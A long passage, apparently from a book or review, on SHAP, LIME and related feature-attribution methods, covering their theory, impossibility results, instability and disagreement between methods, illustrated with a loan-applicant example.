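The speed mattered because many companies and hospitals used tree models. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) described them as the most popular non-linear models of the time, with uses in finance, advertising, customer retention and supply chains. They were often more accurate than neural networks on tables whose columns each have their own meaning, such as income or age. Boosted trees beat neural networks and linear models on all three of the paper's medical data sets.

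Sampling can be fast enough to explain one refusal, but a bank that wants to check its model needs scores for thousands of applicants. The paper estimated that general-purpose methods would have taken almost two days of processor time to explain the predictions for its kidney-disease data, with 10,745 patient visits and 333 features, and more than three years to compute the joint effects of pairs of features. TreeSHAP made both practical and removed the random variation between runs. XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used packages for building boosted trees, incorporated the algorithm, so many analysts could get SHAP scores from software they already had.

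"Exact" here describes how credit is divided once a value function has been chosen. The original version of TreeSHAP needs no background data because it uses the training counts stored in the trees. It estimates the model's average output among people who share the known features, and Chen and colleagues class it as biased because the counts only approximate that average. Another version fills in absent features from background data. Its scores are exact for that value function, but its running time grows with the number of background rows. Chen and colleagues recommend tree models for tabular data partly because they are so easy to explain this way.

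The 2018 paper also tested whether TreeSHAP finds the features that matter most to a model. In each of 2,928 tweets about airlines, the researchers took the word with the most negative score and replaced its value with that word's value in another random tweet. If the word was well chosen, the model's sentiment score should rise. The total rise was largest when TreeSHAP chose the words, ahead of the Saabas method and three measures of overall importance. The comparison with the Saabas method is fair, but the other three could pick only one word for the whole data set, so they were easy to beat.

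### Linear models and neural networks

When a model is linear and values for absent features are drawn from background data, each feature's Shapley score simplifies to its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and its average in that data. If every extra 1,000 of income adds half a percentage point to the estimate, an applicant who earns 8,000 more than average has an income score of 4 percentage points.

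Deep SHAP extends this idea to neural networks. A network consists of many small components, and the exact Shapley values of a single component are often easy to calculate. Deep SHAP works backwards from the output, as DeepLIFT does. At each component it calculates each input's share of the score's change, per unit of change in that input, and it multiplies these rates together from layer to layer until it reaches the features. The results are only approximate because the multiplication treats each component as linear, which it usually isn't. The method takes roughly as much computation as running the network once for each background input, however many features there are. Chen and colleagues describe the scores as biased but useful in practice.

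### The plots that most users see

Most users see SHAP scores in plots rather than as lists of numbers. The usual plot for a single prediction starts from the model's average output and shows features that raised the prediction as red bars and features that lowered it as blue bars. The length of each bar shows the size of the score.

The summary plot covers a whole data set. Each feature has its own row, and each person appears as one dot in every row. A dot's horizontal position is the person's SHAP value for that feature, and its colour shows the value of the feature itself, from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many people have similar SHAP values. The features with the largest sums of absolute SHAP values are at the top.

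Lundberg and colleagues drew such a plot for a model that predicted deaths over 20 years among 9,932 Americans in a national health survey. Age was at the top, and its dots changed smoothly from blue to red as the predicted risk rose. Systolic blood pressure had a large effect only for the minority of people whose pressure was high. A bar chart of average importance would not have shown this, because a small effect on everyone and a large effect on a few people can have the same average.

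The paper interpreted the long tails on the right of the plot as evidence that extreme measurements "can significantly raise your risk of death". The plot can't support that claim because it shows only how the measurements moved the model's prediction, and a measurement can predict death without causing it.

A dependence plot shows one feature in more detail, with its value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the plot for blood pressure, people with the same reading had quite different SHAP values. Colouring the dots by age showed that these values differed because high blood pressure raised the model's prediction more for younger people.

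The paper introduced SHAP interaction values, which assign a score to every pair of features, to separate such joint effects from each feature's own effect. For "not bad", the values would be −0.2 for "not", −0.4 for "bad" and 0.9 for their joint effect. Ordinary SHAP scores split the joint effect equally between the two words, giving 0.25 for "not" and 0.05 for "bad". In the health data, people with the same blood pressure had almost the same score for it once the joint effects were removed, and the interaction with age accounted for most of the earlier spread.

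## What proofs say the scores can and cannot show

The choice of value function, which SHAP's uniqueness theorem leaves open, can even give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

### A feature and its copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows this with a small example. A model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. x₁ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and x₂ is always a copy of x₁. The model outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average.

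Independent removal, SHAP's usual practice, fills absent features from background data regardless of the known values. When only x₂ = 1 is known, the software still sets x₁ to 0 half the time, so the average output stays at 0.5. Conditional removal uses only values that fit the known features. If x₂ is 1, x₁ must be 1 too, and the average output rises to 1.

| Known features | Output, independent removal | Output, conditional removal |
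|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of x₁** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Score of x₂** | 0 | 0.25 |

With independent removal, x₂ never adds anything, but with conditional removal, whichever feature joins first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the two share the credit. Sarpong and Commey note that the two kinds of removal agree only when the features are independent, and an applicant's income, debts and savings rarely are.

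In their 2017 paper, Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal. Conditional averages are hard to calculate, so Kernel SHAP approximates them by drawing the absent features independently. Researchers have since argued over whether this approximation made the scores worse or better.

### True to the model or true to the data

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, objected that conditional removal gives credit to features the model never uses. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. It used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also got nonzero scores. An auditor checking for discrimination could wrongly conclude from such a score that a model relies on a person's sex.

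They also found that conditional averages can fail when the software computes them directly from the training data. If nobody else has a patient's exact blood pressure, the average for that blood pressure includes only that patient and equals the patient's own prediction. When every value is unique, the first feature to join gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Averaging over similar patients helps, but the scores then depend on how similar the patients have to be.

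Sundararajan and Najmi preferred to take the values of absent features from a single reference input, a method they called Baseline Shapley. It never assigns credit to a feature the model doesn't use, and they proved a uniqueness theorem for it. Someone still has to choose the reference input, and in lending that choice is partly a legal question.

Janzing and colleagues reached a similar view by reasoning about cause and effect. They distinguished an applicant's real income from the income entered into the model. A higher income may lead to higher savings, but changing the income entered on a form doesn't change the savings entered on it. To measure how one number affects the output, the software should therefore set that number and let the others vary as they usually do. By this argument, Kernel SHAP's approximation was right and the 2017 definition was wrong.

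Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, saw serious faults in both options and called the choice a "catch-22". Like LIME for tables, independent removal runs the model on impossible inputs. In the copy example, it runs the model with x₁ set to 1 and x₂ set to 0, which never happens. The model's outputs for such inputs may be arbitrary, but they still affect the scores.

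Conditional removal avoids impossible inputs, but its scores depend on which features are included. Suppose a model outputs 1 if an applicant has both a steady job and savings, and 0 otherwise. Half of all applicants have a steady job and half have savings, independently of each other. For an applicant with both, each feature scores 0.375. Under the formulas of Kumar and colleagues, adding a third feature that always matches savings raises the job's score to 0.417, while savings and its duplicate score 0.167 each. The model's output for every real applicant stays the same. If the duplicates were a protected characteristic and a perfect stand-in for it, two audits of the same model could give different figures for discrimination, depending on whether they included one or both.

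Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argued in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice depends on what the user wants to learn. In their view, an applicant who wants a different decision needs scores true to the bank's model, which requires independent removal. A biologist looking for genes that affect a disease cares little about any one model and needs scores true to the data.

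They tested both cases. For loans, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, an online lender, to predict who would default. They then set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further when they chose the features by independent removal. This result was almost certain in advance because the model was linear in the log odds of default. In a linear model, setting a feature to its average lowers the output by exactly that feature's independent score.

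For biology, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional removal found more of the 40 than independent removal did, partly because the model was a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. With an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over the whole group, independent removal also spread the credit. In a third example, a model of mortality did not use body mass index, but conditional removal gave it credit because it is correlated with waist size and other features. They suggest that such scores could help to detect a model that indirectly relies on a forbidden characteristic.

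*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third position, based on the fact that changing one feature in the real world may change others. If an applicant earns more, her savings may grow, and both changes would affect the bank's estimate. The method credits income with the total effect and splits that credit into a direct and an indirect part. This may be closest to what an applicant wants to know, but the bank would first need to know which features cause which.

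As the Lasso example suggests, when two features are interchangeable, one training run may produce a model that relies on the first and the next run a model that relies on the second. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of such features can match each model, stay the same after retraining, and place one feature above the other all at once. If two models rank the features in opposite orders, a fixed ranking that places one above the other must contradict one of the models. Averaging the scores of many models solves the problem only by ranking the features as tied. The proof has been checked in the proof checker Lean, and it applies however the software removes features.

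### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Trouble can also arise when features are independent. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two independent features, each either 0 or 1, for which both kinds of removal give the same scores. The model outputs 1 when x₁ is 1. When x₁ is 0, it outputs −1/2 if x₂ is 0 and 3/2 if x₂ is 1.

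The input (1, 1) gives an output of 1. As long as x₁ stays at 1, changing x₂ does not change the output. If all four possible inputs are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. Knowing only that x₁ is 1 raises the average to 1, and knowing only that x₂ is 1 raises it to 1.25, the average of 1 and 3/2.

| Order of joining | x₁ adds | x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
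| x₂, then x₁ | 1 − 1.25 = −0.25 | 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5 |
| Average | 0 | 0.25 |

The feature that fixes the output scores zero, and the feature that can't change it gets all the credit.

Examples like this go back to 2023 and rely on a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set in which every feature is needed for that guarantee. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives cases in which a relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one has a nonzero score. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs.

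These functions look artificial, so Létoffé and colleagues also built models with continuous inputs and outputs, including one whose output never jumps. In those models x₁ still scores 0, and x₂ scores 0.5. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explainability "fundamentally flawed". It suggests the flaw arises because every coalition of players is acceptable in a game, but an explanation should perhaps leave some sets of features out of the average.

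Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's rule but use a value function that gives a set of features 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone has value 1 and x₂ alone has value 0. Feature x₁ therefore adds 1 whether it is added first or second, and the corrected scores are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Under this value function, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

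A defender of SHAP can reply that its scores divide up the difference between one output and the average output, which in this example is 0.25, and were never meant to measure sufficiency. Janzing and colleagues thought it made sense that a feature exactly at its average gets no credit in a model that adds its features, because an average value can't explain an unusual output.

That reply justifies the arithmetic, but not how people read the result. The zero for x₁ comes from averaging a contribution of 0.25 in one order and −0.25 in the other. A user who sees only the zero can't tell whether the model ignores x₁.

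The corrected scores also have drawbacks. They are never negative and always add up to 1, so they could not show the refused applicant that her debts lowered her estimate by 12 points. If a model outputs a percentage, someone must decide how close two estimates have to be to count as the same. Finally, a single exception, however rare, makes a set insufficient.

Checking for exceptions is slow in complex models, so the group's software, nuSHAP, can check a sample of inputs. Létoffé and colleagues compared its rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular data sets and one of handwritten digits, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. They report "essentially no correlation" between the two. That description fits the digits, where the average overlap was 0, and several larger tables, where it was 0.2 or less, but not two small data sets, where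 it was 0.84 (for one about irises) and 0.7. A low overlap also doesn't show that SHAP is wrong, since the two tools measure different things.

### The impossibility theorem

The refused applicant may care less about averages than about whether a higher income would help her. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions can answer such questions. Two of the four researchers, Natasha Jaques and Pang Wei Koh, had positions at the University of Washington.

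They treated the question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the bank's estimate rises with income near the applicant's present income, and the alternative that it falls. The applicant sees only the scores and may use any rule to decide between the two hypotheses. The rule's specificity is the probability that she keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true. Since she doesn't know which model the bank uses, each rate is calculated for the model on which her rule does worst.

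Someone who ignores the scores and rejects the null hypothesis with probability τ has a sensitivity of τ and a specificity of 1 − τ. The theorem states that no rule based on the scores can do better:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

This holds for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the model's average output over the background data, a property Lundberg and Lee called local accuracy. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

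The theorem also makes two assumptions. The background data must include some values outside the range the user is asking about, though a single training example can be enough. The set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition, because a common type consists entirely of such pieces.

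For example, suppose that only income affects the bank's estimate. As income goes from 5,000 below the applicant's to 5,000 above it, the estimate rises steadily from 50% to 60% in model A and falls steadily from 60% to 50% in model B. Both models give her 55%. Half of the background applicants have incomes spread evenly over this range, so their average estimate is also 55% in both models. If the other half average 85% in both, the overall average is 70%. By completeness, income's score must then be 55 − 70 = −15 in both models.

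A higher income would help her under model A and hurt her under model B, but the scores are identical. Any rule she applies to them must reject the null hypothesis with the same probability for both models, which is all the bound means. The score can also change when the behaviour near her does not. If the other half average 25%, the overall average falls to 40%, and income scores +15 in both models.

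Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the proof can use models in which the other features have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model has both. So a positive score doesn't guarantee that raising the feature will raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that changing the feature will leave the output the same. They mention a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values as a sign that certain rules for admitting patients had no effect on the measured survival benefit. The theorem shows only that the scores could not guarantee this conclusion, not that it was false.

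The theorem is about what users can't learn from a method that has both completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Other researchers sometimes misdescribe it. Caraker and colleagues write that the two properties cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

A worst case might be very rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the score has the wrong sign for simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, where a is a random number from the standard bell curve. Take n = 2 and the input x = 1. If the background values average 0 and their squares average 0.75, the score is 0.25a − 1, and the slope of the curve is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens about 31% of the time. In general, the paper proves that the sign is wrong for between 25% and 50% of these curves if the background values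 raised to the power n average between 0.5 and 1.

### Tests on trained networks

Training might favour models whose scores are more reliable than the theorem guarantees. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular data sets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three sets of small images. They trained ten neural networks on each data set and explained 20 test examples per network. For images, they checked only a sample of ten pixels.

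The researchers found the true answers by running the networks again on 20 copies of each example, with one feature moved up or down by as much as 10% of its range. The first task was to predict whether raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it. The second was to predict whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature, as it might be if a network relied on a watermark in an X-ray. They tried 40 cut-off points for turning the scores into answers.

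SHAP and integrated gradients did little better or worse than random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods, namely LIME, the gradient and SmoothGrad, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. The gradient is the slope of the model's output at the input, and SmoothGrad averages it over nearby points. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

This is stronger evidence about ordinary models than the theorem, but it covers only small or standard networks and questions about small changes. SHAP is poorly suited to such questions because it compares an input with the whole background. For LIME, the researchers drew the perturbed inputs from a narrow bell curve around each example, whereas LIME's default version for tables draws them from the whole range of the data. LIME's good results therefore may not carry over to the scores most users of the software get.

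The theorem doesn't cover LIME because LIME isn't complete. Its weights don't have to add up to the difference between the output and the average, so a change in the model's behaviour far from the input being explained doesn't have to change the scores. Although the theorem doesn't prove that LIME fails, LIME has no guarantee of success, and in many of the experiments it did no better than guessing.

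Simple models avoid the problem for another reason. In a linear model, each input has the same slope everywhere. If income raises the estimate for distant applicants, it must also raise the estimate near this one, so nobody can build linear versions of models A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods recover a linear model's behaviour correctly. They suspect that the networks they trained on tabular data were often nearly linear, which would explain why the gradient worked well there.

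In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the influence of distant inputs from Shapley-based scores. Their method changes the absent features only slightly, around their present values, and measures how much the model's output varies. A feature is important if holding it constant reduces that variation. The scores add up to a change in variance instead of a change in output, so the method isn't complete in the theorem's sense. It did better than Kernel SHAP and LIME in the group's own tests. But for a linear model, the score depends on the square of a feature's weight, so it can't show the applicant whether she should earn more or less.

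Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of deciding exactly what one wants to know and running the model on altered inputs until the answer is clear. They proved that this works if there is a limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs of the model would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. For a single feature, the same formula gives a 92% detection rate after five runs.

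### When a score narrows down the possibilities

The impossibility theorem concerns particular questions about one feature. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues asked more generally whether we can learn anything about a model's other predictions from an explanation. One of them, Ulrike von Luxburg, had earlier analysed LIME with Garreau.

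Their definition starts from what the user already knows. Let F be the set of all models that the bank might be using. Once the applicant learns that her estimate is 55%, only the models that give her 55% remain, and these form the set F_predict. Once she also sees the scores, only the models that would produce those scores remain, and these form F_explain. Now pick a random sample S of other applicants. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough sample,

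Pr( F_explain restricted to S is strictly smaller than F_predict restricted to S ) > 0

"Restricted to S" means that only the models' predictions for the people in S count. An informative explanation therefore has some chance of ruling out a set of predictions that was possible before. If an explanation fails to meet even this low standard, the applicant can draw no certain conclusion from the scores about how the model treats any such sample of people.

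An explanation can rule out some models without narrowing down the possible predictions for people in the sample. A decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is almost always zero. A zero gradient at the applicant's data rules out trees that jump exactly there. But for each of those trees, another tree jumps slightly to one side and makes the same predictions for everyone in the sample.

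Günther and colleagues proved that, for SHAP with independent removal, whether the scores are informative depends on the depth of the tree. If a tree may have any depth, the scores are uninformative. They depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can put a tiny box around each person in the sample and give that person any prediction, without changing its outputs for the inputs that affect her scores.

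More surprisingly, the same is true of additive models built from trees of unlimited depth. SHAP correctly recovers what each feature contributes to her estimate, relative to that feature's average contribution. But a component can change abruptly at any point, so its contribution may be completely different for someone who earns slightly more. Even perfectly accurate scores for her estimate therefore give her no information about that person's.

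SHAP becomes informative if the user knows the tree has at most K levels of tests. Such a tree has at most 2^K end points, so it can't give every person in a large sample a separate box. The theorem covers single trees, but companies often use boosted models, which add up many trees and can divide the data much more finely.

Correlated features can make SHAP uninformative even for simple models. Günther and colleagues considered models that are constant on each square of a grid, and data in which the second feature always equals the first, as in the copy example. When the models' average output is zero, independent removal gives uninformative scores because they depend partly on the model's outputs on squares that contain no data. Changing those outputs can produce any scores without changing the prediction for any real person.

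Gradients are also uninformative for differentiable models in general, but they are informative if both the slope and the rate at which it changes have known limits. Günther and colleagues count LIME among the methods that calculate a variant of the gradient. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, but they apply only to excluding models with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models very unlikely.

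### From the worst case to an ordinary model

A worst-case proof can refute a general claim. If a software company claims that a positive SHAP score always means that raising the feature will help, models A and B disprove this. The proof can't show how often the scores mislead about models that banks actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues found infinitely many counterexamples, but these could still be a tiny share of the models that training produces. For example, a tree could put a separate box around each person in a sample, but a developer who tests models on new data would have good reason to reject it.

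Restricting the model can make the scores more useful, but sometimes it makes them unnecessary. If a bank trains its model so that the estimate never falls as income rises, this rules out model B. The bank then knows that a higher income can't hurt the applicant, whatever score her income received. Günther and colleagues recommend giving people such facts about the model along with the scores, for example how complex it is or how quickly its output can change.

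They still regard uninformative explanations as reasonable aids for exploring data or debugging code. A developer who sees a high score for a watermark in an X-ray can change the watermark and rerun the model, so a misleading score wastes little more than time. The refused applicant usually can't rerun the bank's model, so if she learns only that her income lowered her estimate by 15 points, she doesn't know whether earning a little more would raise it.

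## How much explanations vary from run to run and method to method

If the refused applicant asked the bank to explain her estimate again, she might get different reasons even though the model and her application had not changed, because LIME draws new randomly altered copies of her application on every run. Her scores may also change if she corrects a small mistake in her stated income, if the bank picks other settings or background data, or if it replaces LIME with SHAP.

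Researchers measure these four sources of variation by changing one thing at a time. To measure sampling noise, they explain the same prediction repeatedly with identical settings. To measure the other three, they compare explanations of almost identical inputs, of one input under different settings, or of one prediction by different methods. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) also lists changes to the model, which matter whenever a bank retrains it.

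### Repeating the same explanation

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures of sampling noise, each running from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index is the average, over every pair of runs, of the share of LIME's selected features that the two runs have in common. If LIME picks seven features each time and two runs have five in common, that pair scores about 71 (5/7 of 100).

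The Coefficients Stability Index compares the sizes of the scores. For each feature, it puts a 95% confidence interval around the score from every run that selected it, then counts how many pairs of intervals overlap. This test is lenient because intervals that barely touch count as agreement, and noisy runs have wide intervals, which overlap more easily.

Visani and colleagues tried both indices on 56,311 loan records from several Italian financial institutions. They trained a boosted-tree model on 20 features and ran LIME ten times on a customer whom the model had correctly classed as a good payer. With a suitable kernel width and ridge penalty, the runs gave consistent explanations, based mainly on the customer's credit-bureau score and the absence of unpaid instalments in the past year. With badly chosen settings, the explanations differed from run to run.

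Calculating the indices took less than 12 seconds on a laptop, so a bank could easily add this check. But the example shows only that bad settings can make LIME unstable, not how often this happens in practice.

### Almost identical inputs

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Their local Lipschitz estimate is:

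L(x) = the maximum, over all x′ within ε of x, of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here E(x) is the list of scores for input x, and ε is a small distance. The double bars denote distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. L is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input. Suppose two applications differ by 0.1 on a standardised scale. If the score for debts goes from −12 to −9 and the score for time in the job goes from −7 to −11, the explanation changes by √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the ratio is 5/0.1 = 50.

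No value of L is right for every purpose, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used it only to compare methods. Even those comparisons need care, because two explanations of the same model can both be exactly right and have different values of L. A linear model's weights are the same for every input, so a method that reports the weights has an L of zero. SHAP multiplies each weight by the feature's distance from its average, so its L equals the largest weight.

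For tabular data, they trained random forests on standard data sets and searched around each test point for the neighbour that changed the explanation most. Some almost identical inputs got considerably different explanations. Adding slight noise to images of handwritten digits barely changed a neural network's predicted probabilities, but it changed some explanations dramatically, especially LIME's. In general, methods that only query the model were less stable than methods that use its gradients. Because LIME and SHAP are slower, they got only 40 search trials per point, compared with 200 for the other methods, so the search probably understated their worst cases.

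Gradient methods also had failures. An almost invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff lowered the predicted probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307 but produced a very different gradient map.

LIME's results may partly reflect sampling noise. Two runs on the same input can give different scores, and dividing that difference by the tiny distance between neighbouring inputs makes it look like extreme sensitivity to the input. The paper does not say whether the researchers kept LIME's random draws fixed. L is also the value for the worst neighbour, not a typical one.

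Smoother models tend to have more stable explanations. In a two-feature example, LIME and SHAP were both stable for a linear classifier but not for a small neural network. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a limit for exactly calculated SHAP scores. If the model's output rarely changes by more than K per unit of distance, the scores rarely change by more than 2√d × K per unit, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, this limit is about nine times K.

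*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a similar limit for a variant of LIME. The limit equals the model's steepest slope divided by twice the spread of the perturbed inputs, so doubling the spread halves it.

### Changing the background data

SHAP scores can change sign when the background data changes, even if the software calculates them exactly. In the earlier linear model, every extra 1,000 of income adds half a percentage point, so an applicant who earns 8,000 more than the average applicant scores +4 for income. If the background is only approved applicants, who earn 8,000 more than she does on average, she scores −4. The bank can measure this variation by repeating the explanation with each background it considers reasonable.

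The software usually uses only a sample of the background rows, which adds noise. If incomes have a standard deviation of 20,000, the average income in 100 random rows will typically be off by about 2,000, which moves the income score by one percentage point. Using more rows reduces this error, but sampling more sets of features does not.

### One score for several kinds of change

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed a reliability index that applies to several kinds of change:

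ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

Δ is the average distance between the original explanation and the explanations after a small, ordinary change. The change may be noise in the input, a redundant feature, further training, a shift in the data or the next step in a time series. The index is 1 if the explanation doesn't change and falls towards 0 as Δ grows.

Sengupta and colleagues describe LIME as sensitive to sampling noise, but their benchmark includes only Deep SHAP and not LIME. They report widespread failures among popular methods, but their figures are hard to interpret. The main table presents its numbers as Δ, so higher should be worse, while the appendix treats the same numbers as reliability scores, so higher should be better. One of SHAP's values is negative, which is impossible for an average distance. The group's own method has a Δ of zero by construction, not by measurement. The index may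 be useful, but these results are weak evidence about how reliable SHAP is.

### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their jobs at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

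Almost all of them thought that the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They looked instead at which features came top, in what order and with what signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. Four of them compare the top features of two explanations, as in this made-up example:

| Rank | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Debts (−) | Debts (−) |
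| 2 | Income (+) | Income (−) |
| 3 | Time in job (−) | Savings (+) |
| 4 | Savings (+) | Postcode (−) |

Feature agreement is the share of top features that appear in both lists, here three out of four, or 0.75. Rank agreement counts only features in the same position, which are debts and income, so it is 0.5. Sign agreement counts shared features with the same sign, which are debts and savings, so it is also 0.5. Signed rank agreement is 0.25 because only debts meets both conditions.

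The remaining two measures compare how the explanations rank whichever features the user cares about. Rank correlation runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that are in the same order in both explanations.

The researchers applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods to models that predicted criminal risk, credit risk, news topics and the contents of photographs. The criminal-risk data described 4,937 defendants with seven features each, so Kernel SHAP could use all 128 possible combinations of those features. For the other data, the researchers generally took enough samples that adding more hardly changed the scores. Sampling noise therefore explains little of the disagreement they found.

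For a neural network trained on the defendants' data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning the two methods tended to rank the features in opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the credit data, which had 20 features. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when both scored the same ready-made regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

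Some disagreement arises because the methods calculate different things. In a linear model, a feature with a large weight and an exactly average value has a large gradient but a SHAP score of zero. Both numbers are correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which assumptions one prefers.

To see how people choose between explanations, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of them to 25 participants, about half from universities and half from companies. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time it was an option. In about a third of cases they cited a method's theory or publication date, and in another third they picked the explanation that better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky if the aim is to find a model's mistakes, because an accurate explanation of a bad model may well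 look wrong.

The paper also reports that 86% of answers about everyday work (12 of 14 people) described either arbitrary rules of thumb or no way to resolve disagreements. Seven people had personal rules, such as using a favourite method, five had no answer, and the other two suggested measuring faithfulness. The study is good evidence that methods disagree on these models, but much weaker evidence of how practitioners in general handle the disagreement.

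### What the remedies fix

Each of the main remedies deals with only part of the variation, and none was designed to stop deliberate manipulation.

| Remedy | Random sampling | Small input changes | Settings and background data | Choice of method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More samples | Shrinks | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Exact TreeSHAP | Disappears | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP | Becomes measurable | Stays | Stays | Stays |
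| Reporting checklist | Stays | Stays | Becomes traceable | Becomes traceable |

Taking more samples requires more runs of the model. TreeSHAP avoids these extra runs, but it works only for tree-based models. Its scores can still jump when a small change to an input sends it down a different branch, and they depend on how the software treats absent features.

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP attach an uncertainty interval to each score. Sameer Singh, who helped create LIME, also helped develop both methods. In the talk *Post Hoc Explanations For ML* (Slack, 2022), another developer, Dylan Slack, showed that LIME explained the same input differently when it used 200 perturbed copies than when it used 2,000. With the intervals, a user can see when there are too few copies to determine a feature's score or even its sign.

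About 95% of 95% intervals should contain the score that a very large sample would give. On four data sets, 94.8% to 97.2% of BayesLIME's intervals contained that score. For BayesSHAP the range was 87.9% to 90.1%, so its intervals were too narrow. The software can estimate how many copies it needs for a chosen precision. In Slack's example, an interval 0.01 wide for one image required 7,634 copies. An interval half as wide would need about four times as many, roughly 30,000.

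Enough copies can remove the uncertainty about a feature's score, but not the surrogate's error. In the "not bad" example, LIME used all four possible versions of the review, so there was no sampling noise. The surrogate still missed the model's scores by 0.1 to 0.4. BayesLIME estimates this error separately. Its intervals are calculated for one kernel width, so they don't show how the scores would change with another.

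Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist asks researchers to state the choices behind their scores. There are five kinds:

- the value function
- the reference input
- the path along which a method adds up gradients
- the distribution of perturbed inputs
- the rule for passing credit back through a network

The value function matters most for SHAP, and the distribution of perturbed inputs matters most for LIME. Reporting these choices takes little effort and doesn't change the scores, but it lets another analyst repeat the calculation and find out why two explanations differ.

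Other remedies reduce variation but have drawbacks. In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) found that wider kernels made LIME more stable but less faithful near the input. Their software finds the widest kernel that still reaches a chosen R². The search took 123 seconds for one person in a health survey and 147 seconds for another. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This changes the model itself, and two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

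### Stability and accuracy

A bank could make LIME give the applicant the same scores every time by fixing its random draws, but those scores would be no more accurate than the scores from any other single run. Similarly, a method that gave every applicant the same list of reasons would be completely stable but uninformative.

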